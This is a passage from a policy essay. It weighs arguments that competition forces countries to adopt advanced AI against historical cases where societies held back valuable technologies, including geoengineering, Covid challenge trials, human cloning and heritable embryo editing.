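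Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes from uses where mistakes can do serious harm. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, partly because it is hard to anticipate how more complex models will fail. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in practice. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group that expects much faster change, quotes this evidence at length. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

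AI Futures Project answers that the most aggressive adopters determine the speed, so hospitals and courts are the wrong ones to watch. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says this happened mostly without their institutions' involvement. The adopters that matter most in its forecast are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and are very good at using AI, so they could automate their own research and then use the resulting systems to overcome other obstacles.

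This is Shulman's haven argument applied to organisations. It is fairly convincing about AI research and less so about total output. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot may give better care, but that won't double the size of an economy. Most of the growth Shulman describes comes from robots and factories, and AI Futures Project acknowledges that the barriers there are higher but thinks they can be overcome.

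AI's rapid progress since 2025 hasn't settled the dispute, because the slow view is mainly about what happens after invention. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks.

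A haven could shorten that delay by relaxing its rules on trials. Kapoor and colleagues themselves want to know whether better regulation or simulated testing could make trials faster. But no government can do away with the time a drug's side effects take to appear, or the time a company needs to reorganise around a new technology. A haven therefore has a large advantage only where the law causes most of the delay.

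So far the economic data fit the slow view's predictions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan endorse the writer Derek Thompson's observation that economic growth has been average, American unemployment has been below 5%, and employment and wages have risen even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation.

In 2024, Shulman answered this kind of evidence by arguing that computers had only ever done a small share of the economy's tasks, so adding more of them brought diminishing returns. He said that a doubling of computing power had historically produced about a fifth of a doubling in the computer industry's revenue. He expects that fraction to rise to one or more as AI becomes able to replace people in every kind of work. The prediction is useful because the fraction should start to rise before growth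 explodes. If AI takes over more kinds of work and the fraction hardly rises, Shulman is probably wrong about the hundredfold gain.

If AI spreads slowly, countries also have less reason to fear permanent defeat. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* uses electricity as an example. Thomas Edison may have won that "race", and he got rich, but the balance of power didn't change and every developed country now has electricity.

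### What a haven would need

Even if explosive growth is possible, a small state probably couldn't start it alone. It would need chips, a lot of electricity, and protection from any country that felt threatened. According to Wiblin, the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most powerful AI chips, and the leading manufacturer of those chips, TSMC, is in Taiwan. If the governments with power over such companies were among those rejecting the technology, a small state that wanted it would struggle to get the equipment.

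Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Reed (2026), in *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, that it would cost a group of American allies something like $500 billion over four years to build an AI model as good as the best American ones. The project would need about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, more than were available to buy at the time. It would also need American coding agents (AI systems that write software), at least at first, because its engineers would be much slower without them.

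The United States could withhold both the chips and the agents. It could also retaliate with tariffs or end intelligence cooperation. Leicht thinks it very unrealistic to expect Washington to keep exporting chips to a project meant to build a powerful model outside American control. The allies would have some leverage, since they could threaten to withhold ASML's machines or South Korean memory chips. The UAE has no comparable leverage in the chip supply chain.

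A haven could avoid most of the cost by inviting a foreign company to bring its own chips and models, which is closer to what Shulman describes. But the company's home government would then have a say in what happened. A small haven would probably need a great power's support, or at least its tolerance. The UAE is therefore a better illustration of the incentives than a prediction of who would move first.

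Refusers may not be able to withhold the technology for long, though. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that hostile states can match the best models within months, because the main techniques are well known and AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to the enriched uranium in nuclear weapons. In June 2026, Leicht estimated that models anyone can download were only about four months behind the best ones. But he expects the gap to grow, because American companies can use their best systems to build better ones and are letting outsiders see less of them.

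An automated economy would have to run enormous numbers of copies of a model, which takes far more chips and electricity than developing one that matches a competitor's. Withholding chips from a rival is therefore more likely to prevent explosive economic growth there than to stop the rival from getting one dangerous model.

### Countries without frontier models

Shulman's argument seems to imply that a country can protect itself by adopting AI. Leicht thinks that for most countries this won't be enough. He expects that, by default, countries that don't build frontier models (the most capable at any given time) will get all the risks and very little of the benefit. AI would disrupt their economies, but they would have no control over the systems and receive little of the profit. Europeans might be richer than before and still be too weak to resist American demands for land or military bases.

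How much a lead matters depends on how quickly factories can use it. Leicht says that if the United States discovers a new material a few months before Europe does, but factories take 24 months to produce anything with it, the head start hardly matters. It would matter much more if automated factories could make a product, test it and use the results in the next design within weeks. The leader would then always be a few months ahead, and its advantages would compound.

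His preferred strategy is for these middle powers to make themselves hard to do without. They could build data centres and offer the capacity to American AI companies, on condition that any model on sale in the United States is also on sale to them. They could also stop foreign investors from buying their most valuable suppliers and manufacturers. A country whose voters blocked data centres would lose some of its bargaining power, a harm that has little to do with growth.

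Leicht applies a similar argument to laws that protect jobs. He expects competition between firms that combine people with AI and firms that employ almost nobody. If workers can't easily move to the tasks that people still do better, the mixed firms lose and mass layoffs happen anyway. This would be a clear case of competition defeating a policy that many voters like. But the argument holds only if the automated firms can sell freely in the protected market, and a government could restrict those sales if it were willing to accept higher prices.

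Leicht is more pessimistic than Shulman about an agreement between the great powers. He argues that an equal slowdown would hurt the United States most, because its whole strategy is a bet on advanced AI, and would give China time to catch up in chip manufacturing. He considers American consent nearly impossible to get. Shulman hoped that each side would give up a chance of dominance to avoid the risk of helplessness, but a government that is confident of winning would find that exchange much less attractive.

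## The argument that societies often refuse valuable technologies

Shulman and Leicht both reason from how much a country could gain by adopting advanced AI. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), by AI Impacts founder Katja Grace, starts from what people have done with valuable technologies so far. Grace thinks people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces they face are weaker than most people suppose.

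### Economic forces are finite

Grace lists valuable technologies that people have slowed down over safety or ethics. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. In the early days of genetic engineering, biologists organised a moratorium on their own work and then agreed guidelines that prohibited certain experiments. The list also includes nuclear power, fracking and human cloning. These cases are better evidence than Grace's general claim that the world "barely pursues any technologies", which proves little because most of the things people could build are useless.

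Grace suspects that people who think about AI treat any economic incentive as unlimited, and so dismiss rules that would only delay dangerous AI or penalties smaller than the possible profits. But profits are finite, and can be weighed against delays, fines and damage to a company's reputation. This is a fair criticism of the strong thesis, though it doesn't show whether the profits from AI would outweigh these deterrents.

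Valuable technologies can also go undeveloped for years when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. In 1930, bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans. Grace takes this as further evidence that economic forces are often too weak to overcome minor obstacles.

Penicillin, though, was neglected rather than refused, much like the aircraft carrier in the British Navy. Its history is evidence against the idea that people quickly adopt anything valuable, but it is weaker evidence about a technology whose value investors already see. The economist Matt Clancy thinks people have explored only a small and partly accidental share of the technologies they could invent. But Clancy also points out that this may not matter much if few of those technologies are useful and inventors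 can reach the useful ones by many routes.

### Holding back without a treaty

Grace also thinks sceptics picture coordination too narrowly, as a worldwide treaty that every party has a reason to break. People coordinate on many things without any agreement. Almost nobody eats sand, because everyone knows it's a bad idea. Almost nobody wears Victorian clothes in the street, because it would look strange, even though many people find them more beautiful than modern ones. People also follow norms about acceptable speech that they privately doubt, because others punish those who break them and sometimes those who don't object when someone else does.

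States and firms could hold back from a technology in similar ways. Governments with similar interests might pass similar laws, or a line of research might become so disreputable that few scientists want to work on it. Grace's impression is that countries with quite different cultures have often been similarly cautious.

But the everyday examples involve little temptation. Someone who wears a frock coat to work gains no power over colleagues who don't. A norm is much harder to maintain when a violator can gain at everyone else's expense, which is the situation the argument from competition describes. Grace replies that an AI likely to kill its own makers would be more like sand, but many people building AI expect to profit from it.

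### What AI Impacts looked for

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three technologies that the group had investigated by October 2023 and that people had resisted despite incentives to pursue them: geoengineering, nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It also lists eleven that the group had not investigated, including airships and the use of nuclear explosions in construction.

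The researchers picked cases that looked promising, so the collection can show how societies refuse technologies but not how often they do. The studies of geoengineering and vaccine trials are also useful because trillions of dollars appear to be at stake in both.

### Cooling the planet

The best-known proposal for geoengineering is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which high-altitude aircraft would spray material that forms reflective particles and cools the Earth. Volcanic eruptions can have a similar cooling effect. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the surface by 0.2–0.6°C over the following year, according to *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (Poulin, 2026).

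In his case study, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger estimated that injection would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring global benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. He put indirect costs, such as lower output from solar panels, at $100 billion a year or less.

The gain to any one actor is much smaller. Heninger thought a large country might have a net gain of about $10 billion a year. A coastal city could protect itself with levees for a similar price or less. The largest oil companies earned $10–25 billion a year and could perhaps have afforded it, but they risked a backlash in important markets.

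The figure for large countries is very uncertain. Heninger based it on what such countries already spend on climate policy and expect to gain from it. If a country instead received a tenth of the global benefit, it would gain $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, ten to a hundred times as much. The costs are uncertain too. The Debrief reported on a study led by Columbia University researchers, who warned that low cost estimates overlook practical problems and the difficulty of governing such a scheme.

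Opponents of geoengineering have acted at several stages. Until 2006, scientists treated the subject as taboo and published only one or two papers a year on it. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel prize-winning atmospheric chemist, wrote in favour of research, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 papers a year. Outdoor experiments remained much harder to carry out. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, so government funding was scarce, and environmental groups campaigned against individual tests.

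Two university projects illustrate this. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) describes a test flight that Harvard researchers planned over Sweden, which would not have released any particles. Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, demanded its cancellation, and about a month later the project's advisory committee put it on hold. Harvard abandoned the whole experiment in 2024. After a few hours of research on each case, Harrison roughly guessed that the campaign had raised the chance of cancellation by 30 to 60 percentage points. The guess for SPICE, a British experiment cancelled in 2012, was only 10 to 30 points, partly because some of its engineers had a conflict of interest, having applied for a related patent.

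Private companies have been less deferential. The American start-up Make Sunsets released sulphur dioxide from balloons in Mexico in 2022, and the Mexican government responded by announcing a ban. The company then found a regulatory haven of sorts in Nevada and California. But by 2025 its balloons had released only about 0.1 tons of sulphur dioxide, according to Poulin, while the Pinatubo eruption released more than 10 million tons. Kloosterman reported in *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (December 2026) that the company had 13 months of cash left.

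Stardust, a US-Israeli start-up, is a more serious venture. It had raised $75 million by September 2026 and wants governments as customers (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). A British government agency has also committed £57 million to research that may include a few small outdoor experiments between 2026 and 2029.

The taboo among scientists and officials is also weakening. A few years ago, hundreds of researchers signed a call to end public funding for solar geoengineering research. In October 2026, more than 250 people attended a summit in Reykjavik on deliberate intervention in the climate (Heatmap News, *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland*, 2026). At a workshop in Washington the month before, the former United Nations official Cynthia Scharf said the conversation was shifting, but mostly in private (Hiar, *Behind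 closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting*, 2026).

American state legislators have meanwhile proposed many bans on geoengineering but passed few. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* (2026) counted 70 bills in 29 states in the latest legislative session that would have banned geoengineering or weather modification, only one of which became law. Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida now have bans, and Florida's covers releasing any substance in the state to change the temperature, the weather or the intensity of sunlight.

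Much of the support for these bills comes from people who believe in "chemtrails", the false theory that aircraft secretly spray harmful chemicals. The bans are therefore poor evidence that the public weighed the benefits of geoengineering and rejected it. They also stopped very little geoengineering, since hardly anyone was doing it in those states. Alaska has since moved away from a ban and towards permits with close oversight, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026).

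### Infecting volunteers

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers vaccinate part of a large group, give the rest a placebo, and wait for enough participants to catch the disease in daily life. In a human challenge trial, they deliberately expose a small number of volunteers to the disease. Steuwer (2024) explains in *The Challenge for Coronavirus Vaccine Testing* that this saves time because nobody has to wait for natural infections.

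Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* recounts that Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within two days of scientists sequencing the virus in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December. Trials took up most of the delay, and the virus killed about 320,000 Americans in the meantime.

Three academics, Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith, proposed challenge trials early in the pandemic, as Freethink's *Volunteers were purposefully infected with COVID-19. Was it worth it?* describes. By September 2020, more than 37,000 people had signed up with one non-profit organisation, according to Parker (2020) in *To find a vaccine for COVID-19, will we have to deliberately infect*. But researchers did not infect anyone until March 2021, when the first volunteers had the virus dripped into their noses at a London hospital, as Rosenheck (2022) describes in *Risk,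 benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*. By then several countries were already vaccinating people.

AI Impacts estimated that going without challenge trials led to losses of $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to 1,000,000 lives. A study cited by the Prindle Institute estimated that such trials would have brought licensing forward by one to eight months and saved between 720,000 and 5,760,000 years of life. Both ends of this range equal 720,000 years of life per month, so the range reflects only uncertainty about how much earlier licensing would have come.

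That uncertainty is considerable. Opponents argued in 2020 that preparing a challenge trial would take one to two years, and that a trial in young, healthy volunteers would provide little evidence about the elderly people most at risk. The London study did begin about a year after the proposal, though ethical disputes caused part of the delay. As sceptics point out in Gavi's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19*, the virus was spreading so fast that ordinary trials with 30,000 to 40,000 people each produced clear results within months.

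The time saved was probably closer to one month than eight, unless governments had prepared in advance, but even one month would have been very valuable.

### How refusals last

In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa draws general lessons from Heninger's research and warns that some of them are speculative. One lesson is about regulators' incentives. People blame a regulator for approving something that goes badly but give it little credit for approving something that goes well, and few complain about a good product that never appeared. Ethics boards that review medical research are in the same position. If a volunteer had died in a Covid challenge trial, the board that approved it would have faced an outcry, but nobody could name the people who died because a vaccine came a month late.

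Regulators are fairly resistant to economic pressure because they don't share in the gains from the technologies they block. Competition could change that only by putting pressure on the politicians who write the regulators' rules. A government that feared losing a war would have a strong reason to change those rules.

Scientists have the most influence over a technology early on, when few outsiders know or care about it. The public and policymakers tend to defer to what they take to be the official scientific view. Scientific communities are also small, so one prestigious person can make a large difference, as Crutzen did. Their members work across borders, which may explain how opposition to geoengineering experiments took hold in so many countries at once. Korzekwa doubts that such a taboo would work for AI, because so many people have already built careers in it.

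Accidents and scandals also shape opinion for decades. Opponents of challenge trials still cite the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, and opponents of nuclear power cite Fukushima. Korzekwa notes it's hard to tell how much these events caused the opposition, because people who already dislike a technology will mention its worst episodes anyway.

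Finally, blocking a technology's use slows its improvement. The cost of making something often falls by a roughly constant fraction each time total production doubles. If that fraction is 20%, the cost falls to about 11% of the original after ten doublings (0.8¹⁰), but only to 64% if opponents stop production after two. People may later conclude that the technology was never worth having. Geoengineering has a similar problem. Opponents object to experiments partly because nobody has shown that the method is safe, and nobody can show that without experiments.

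This kind of lock-in depends on nearly everyone refusing the technology. If one large country keeps building it, that country learns to do so more cheaply, and the countries that refused can later buy or copy the improved version. Refusal therefore becomes harder to maintain over time for a country that refuses alone, though it may become easier if nearly all countries refuse together.

### Maas's catalogue

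Three case studies can't show whether refusal is common. Matthijs Maas's survey of about 160 candidate cases is much broader, though Maas says many need further analysis. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Maas's essay presenting the survey, gives several examples. Mechanised sawmills went unused in England for centuries because people wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. A Soviet committee cancelled an early form of the internet. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on weapons that would have spread radioactive dust. Edward Teller's plan for a 10-gigaton nuclear bomb never got past the design stage.

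Maas argues that even a long list like this probably undercounts restraint, because rejected plans are less well known than weapons that were built, and some leave no record at all. Historians may also assume that a technology was abandoned because it couldn't have worked, when the people involved were worried about its risks or about public opinion.

This is persuasive up to a point, but bad ideas also leave little trace. For every valuable technology that a government quietly gave up, it may have dropped dozens of proposals because they were too expensive or didn't work. The missing records therefore mean that there were more refusals than we know of, but we can't infer from them what share of valuable technologies people refused.

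The cases on the list also have very different causes. Weavers could have used the flying shuttle, a device that speeds up hand looms, thousands of years before its invention in 1733, but Maas says nobody had seen the opportunity. Cost helped to end work on nuclear-powered aircraft. According to Maas, infighting or political instability ended some other projects.

Critics dispute Maas's example of the electric car, which was about as popular in America as the petrol car in the early 1900s. Maas attributes its decline to customers who thought petrol cars more masculine and better suited to touring. The critics think it more likely that batteries weren't good enough, noting that the energy they can store for their weight rose roughly fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. A defender of Maas answered that the two explanations overlap, because people thought of electric cars as feminine partly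 because of their short range. If so, better batteries would probably have changed that image too.

### A test for true refusals

Disputes like this one are easier to settle with a fixed standard. A case is a true refusal of a valuable technology if it meets three conditions:

1. The technology worked, or people at the time had good reason to think it would.
2. Someone able to adopt it could have profited, in money, power or whatever else they wanted.
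3. They declined for other reasons, such as ethics, public opposition or possible harm to others.

Profit has to mean what the actor would have gained if opponents had imposed no penalties. Korzekwa imagines that a drug company might not have survived if it had defied regulators and infected volunteers in a trial. If the trial counted as "unprofitable" for that reason, the most effective kind of public resistance could never count as refusal.

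The electric car of 1910 is probably not an example of a society refusing a valuable technology, because it didn't do what most drivers wanted. The flying shuttle isn't one either, because nobody refused it. English sawmills may be an example, although the refusal came from a mistake about the law.

**Geoengineering** is only a partial example of a society refusing a valuable technology. Volcanoes and climate models give good reason to think that it would cool the planet, but Poulin notes that some simulations also predicted severe regional effects on rainfall. If countries used it for a long time and then stopped suddenly, temperatures could rise rapidly. A government that holds back for these reasons may be prudently protecting its own citizens. Societies have also had little time to refuse it. By some estimates, the necessary infrastructure would take two decades to build, and most of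 the benefits Heninger describes would arrive around mid-century. Korzekwa isn't surprised that nobody has deployed it yet. Opposition to small experiments is a better example of refusal, because they posed very little direct risk and could have produced valuable information.

It is even less clear whether anyone could profit from geoengineering. Korzekwa considers this the biggest reason to doubt all three AI Impacts cases, since the incentive to pursue the technologies might have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. A country that cooled the planet would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with everyone, including its rivals. So a country that refused would lose nothing when another went ahead, unless the other chose a level of cooling that harmed the country that refused. Geoengineering therefore provides almost no evidence about whether competition can overcome public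 resistance.

That could change. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, argues that states and companies increasingly pursue geoengineering for strategic advantage. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, concluded that ten states could build the hundred or more special aircraft needed to cool the planet by 1°C by mid-century, but that only the United States and China could go ahead against strong opposition. If either came to see control of the climate as a source of power, the other might feel it had to respond.

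**Challenge trials** are a better example. Researchers had run at least 60 of them between 1970 and 2018, on 25 different pathogens, so the method was well established. The main doubt is whether they could have prepared one for Covid in time. Vaccine makers had only a modest incentive to move faster, because demand would have been much the same a month or two later and they could not charge for every life saved. Governments had a far stronger incentive, since their citizens were dying and their economies were partly shut. Ethical objections were a large part of why governments held back, though practical doubts contributed.

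Challenge trials are a fairly good example of collective refusal without a treaty. No government used one to get a vaccine approved first, though many wanted to be ahead. But the refusal had to last only about a year before ordinary trials made it matter much less. A government that had used a challenge trial would also have gained a few weeks or months of better health, but no lasting power over the others.

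The profits from AI are much easier to capture. Korzekwa pointed out in 2023 that Microsoft had just invested $10 billion in OpenAI, which it would be unlikely to have done if the benefits were going to spread evenly across the world. A reader replying to the essay *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* added that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, so politicians will find AI harder to restrict.

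Maas, too, doubts that AI has the features that made restraint easier in the past, such as a long and uncertain path to profitable use or a single institution in charge. In 2022 Maas also thought public aversion to AI was weak or absent, which is no longer true. Korzekwa adds another reason that past successes may be hard to repeat. Two nuclear plants are about twice as dangerous as one, so a norm that prevents most plants prevents most of the harm. But if a single AI system could endanger the whole world, a norm that almost everyone followed might still fail.

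## The argument that governments copy one another more than they compete

Governments everywhere wanted a Covid vaccine quickly, yet none used a challenge trial to get one first. The economist Robin Hanson thinks such uniformity is common, and hard to explain if states mainly compete. In *The World Forager Elite* (2020), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he discusses a book that blames changing American attitudes for holding back nuclear power and aviation. He asks why one nation's refusal would stop a technology if dozens of nations compete, since the others should then be more eager to try it.

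Hanson accepts that these two technologies have special features. Nuclear power is close to weapons technology, so the great powers may have pressed other countries to restrict it. Few countries could have built reactors or airliners their own way. But he sees the same uniformity where these explanations don't apply. Nearly all countries copied the American decision to nationalise the radio spectrum, although the United States had begun with a system of property rights that Hanson considers better. Almost all countries also have regulations that block most public prediction markets, where people bet on future events.

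### How a world consensus forms

Hanson argues that elites around the world talk to one another, reach a consensus, and press the authorities in each country to follow it. Experts take part, but elites can overrule them or favour the few who dissent. He compares this with bands of foragers, who in his account gossiped about a problem until they agreed what to do, then complied to avoid losing status. These bands had no formal rules, but their prestigious members had far more influence.

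Regulators go along with the consensus because they take much more blame for a failure if they had deviated from what other regulators were doing. A small model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a regulator gets credit G if a technology it permits turns out well, blame B if it turns out badly, and neither if it forbids the technology. If p is the chance of a bad result, the regulator does better by permitting the technology when

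(1 − p)G > pB, or p < G / (G + B)

Let G be 1. If blame is 10 when most other countries also permit the technology and 40 when the regulator acts alone, the regulator will accept a risk of up to about 9% in the first case and only about 2.4% in the second. A technology with a 5% chance of turning out badly could therefore be legal everywhere or illegal everywhere, given the same evidence and regulators, and no single regulator would have a reason to change. The numbers are invented, but there is some range of risks for which this happens whenever acting alone brings extra blame.

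Competition could break such a consensus by raising G, the credit for success. At a 5% risk, a regulator acting alone would permit the technology if G rose from 1 to a little over 2. But the people who decide would have to receive credit for their country's gains, and Korzekwa pointed out that regulators usually don't.

Hanson credits the economist John Nye with the point that when a technology is new, only a few nations may be able to pursue it, and they set the first standards. Other nations become able to use it later, but their cautious regulators hesitate to defy standards that most countries already follow. Shulman also expects a few early movers to have great influence, but he thinks latecomers will follow them out of envy or fear rather than caution.

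If Hanson is right, policy should vary more over time than between countries. Countries can all refuse a technology without a treaty, and almost all of them can stop refusing it at once if elites change their minds. His example of a sudden change is early 2020, when public health authorities first planned to treat Covid much like other recent viruses, and then most of the world adopted lockdowns and masks. Hanson says no strong new evidence had appeared, but that is disputable. Hospitals in northern Italy were soon overflowing, and governments watching the same news might have reached the same conclusion separately.

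The main difficulty in testing the theory is that similar policies don't prove that governments copied one another. Readers of Hanson's post suggested other causes. Regulators of the same industry may converge on good practice, and accidents put politicians everywhere under pressure to prevent a repeat. A better test needs a country that broke with the consensus, or a technology on which major powers disagreed for a long time.

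Hanson thinks the conformity he describes is a loss. In his view, countries try far too few alternatives to find out what works, and well-educated amateurs too often prevail over the people who know most. Someone who wants the whole world to hold back from a dangerous technology has more reason to welcome conformity, but can't count on elites to reject the right technologies.

### Human cloning

Reproductive cloning means creating a child with the same nuclear genome as an existing person. Hanson notes that many people expected China to defy the consensus against it, and that China didn't. *An ethical framework for human genomic enhancement in China* reports that a 2021 amendment to Chinese criminal law covers the cloning of human embryos. South Africa banned reproductive cloning in 2003. *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law* (Thaldar, Soni and colleagues, 2025) connects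 that ban with worldwide anxiety after the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell.

The pattern fits Hanson's theory, but cloning is a weak test of it. Cloned children would take about twenty years to grow up, and it isn't obvious how a few thousand of them would make a nation richer or stronger. The procedure would also be dangerous for the children. Countries could have refused cloning separately, for good reasons, and a consensus against it would have had hardly any competitive pressure to overcome.

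### Editing embryos

In heritable genome editing, a doctor would change an embryo's DNA and then use the embryo to start a pregnancy, so that the child and any descendants inherited the change. This could in principle rid a family of a genetic disease permanently, and it might also be cheap. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites an estimate of as little as a few thousand dollars, while gene therapies for patients routinely cost millions. The estimate came from Lucas Harrington, who later co-founded Preventive, a company that wants to edit embryos.

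For a while, China seemed likely to differ from other countries on embryo editing. In 2015 a team led by Huang Junjiu at Sun Yat-sen University became the first to edit human embryos in the laboratory, using embryos that could never have become children. Zou, Li and Tao (2025), in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, report that *Nature* and *Science* rejected the paper, most Western scientists disapproved of the work, and many people abroad thought China's rules too lenient. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. He had used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point.

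Scientists in China and abroad condemned the experiment. A Chinese court convicted He Jiankui of illegal medical practice and sentenced him to three years in prison. It also fined him three million yuan, about $430,000 at the time, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*. China then changed its civil and criminal codes to forbid implanting edited embryos. If states had seen this as a race, China might have defended its lead and others might have hurried to catch up.

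Other countries took much the same position. Zou and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 96 countries in which none allowed heritable editing and 70 had clear policies against it. No worldwide treaty forbids the practice, but a 1997 European convention does in the countries that ratified it.

Countries agreed much less about editing embryos purely for laboratory research. The Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries* reports that 11 countries in the survey explicitly permitted it, 23 prohibited it (four of them with exceptions), and 56 had no policy. The Center campaigns against heritable editing, and its staff helped carry out the survey. So the consensus covers only the use that troubles people most. Hanson would expect this, since he thinks elites step in when a subject stirs moral feelings.

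But governments also have practical reasons to say no. CRISPR often changes some of an embryo's cells and not others, and doctors can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so they can't be sure before a pregnancy that an edit has worked throughout. Few couples need the technology, because most of those at risk can screen their embryos and choose a healthy one. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that editing might help with fewer than a dozen American births a year. But sub-Saharan Africa may have thousands of couples who would be certain to pass on sickle cell disease. Even so, heritable editing isn't yet a clear case of governments refusing a valuable technology, because nobody has shown that it works well enough.

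South Africa's policy is harder to explain without international influence. In May 2024 the country's National Health Research Ethics Council adopted guidelines that opened a path to research on heritable editing, including possible clinical trials. The guidelines limited this research to preventing serious genetic disorders and providing immunity to life-threatening diseases. South Africa had a special interest in the second aim because tuberculosis and HIV kill so many people there. The science is still a long way from offering such immunity.

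Critics called the guidelines reckless and argued that the 2003 law on cloning already prohibited heritable editing. In November the council's own chair said that such editing was unlawful. The national genetics society endorsed a moratorium the following month, and in 2025 the council repealed the guidelines and promised more consultation.

Thaldar and colleagues note that leading critics had served on international bodies, including a World Health Organization committee on genome editing. They think the critics' international prestige mattered more than South African law or public opinion. They are hardly neutral, since theirs was the interpretation of the 2003 law that the critics were attacking. They also concede that the council had consulted only research ethics committees, which left the guidelines politically weak. Still, the dispute was about law and legitimacy, and they mention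 no new finding about the safety of editing in their account of the repeal. The repeal is consistent with pressure to conform, though a badly prepared policy might have collapsed anyway.

There is little sign that the South African public demanded the repeal. In a 2022 study by the same research group, an overwhelming majority of participants supported editing to prevent serious inherited conditions, if it was safe and effective. The participants had discussed the subject at length, so their views may differ from most people's. Elsewhere, opinion depends on the question. A 2020 Pew survey of 20 countries found median support of 60% for editing to reduce a baby's risk of serious disease and 14% for editing to increase intelligence. Yet in 16 of those countries, according to Undark, majorities called gene-editing research a misuse of technology. Because opinion is so unsettled, elites have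 a lot of freedom to decide what the public wants. On Hanson's theory, public resistance matters mainly if elites take it up, and elites may also refuse a technology that much of the public would accept.

### Companies looking for a way around the rules

Since 2025 several American companies have hoped to bring heritable editing to patients. Their main legal obstacle is a clause that Congress has added to spending bills every year for about a decade, which prevents the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos. Undark reports that people at a conference in Berkeley in June 2025 discussed both getting the clause removed and going abroad. Max Berry, co-founder of the biotech company Nucleostream, said that a well-funded group could probably implant edited embryos in another country within 12 to 24 months. A month earlier, three professional societies had estimated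 that it would take much more than a decade just to understand the risks.

Preventive was considering doing some of its work in the United Arab Emirates, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Undark cites. Another company, Bootstrap Bio, considered testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, an economic zone in Honduras with loose rules on clinical studies.

So far the havens have attracted more talk than activity. Bootstrap Bio shut down in late 2025 and Manhattan Genomics in early 2026. A WIRED article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society attributes the closures to money problems and internal conflict. Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, then started Origin Genomics, which promised to operate only in the United States and under independent ethics oversight. By September 2026 it was testing its gene-repair technology on cells in New York (Stein 2026, *This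 startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*).

A haven for embryo editing should be far easier to set up than one for advanced AI, because a fertility clinic probably needs neither scarce chips nor a great power's support. Yet Zou and colleagues report that, as of 2025, no country had officially endorsed a clinical trial. This supports Hanson's view, though the shortage of likely patients alone may explain it.

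Demand would grow if editing could make children more intelligent, which Berry thought nearly everyone in the room wanted. Experts doubt that it would work, because intelligence depends on many genes and on upbringing. But if it did, parents might feel they had to use it because other parents did. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and technology policy at Arizona State University, expects many people to use such a technology reluctantly. Families would then be competing long before any government could see an effect on its economy or army.

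The scientific consensus against heritable editing may also be loosening without pressure from a haven. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved the practice from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted". In 2026 a team at Columbia University reported editing human embryos with base editing, a more precise method, but not for use in pregnancies. Alexis Komor, a stem-cell researcher in San Diego, told Scientific American that the team may have broken a "gentleman's agreement" among American academics. Dieter Egli, who led the team, denied that the work opened the way to enhancement, because the method had proved toxic to some embryos.

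Which countries legalise editing, and when, could help to distinguish the two theories. If respected scientific bodies decide that editing is safe enough, Hanson's theory implies that many countries will legalise it within a few years, including countries with nothing to lose by waiting. If competition is the main force, one country should legalise it first and attract patients and companies, and the countries losing them should be the next to change.

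### Two continents and their crops

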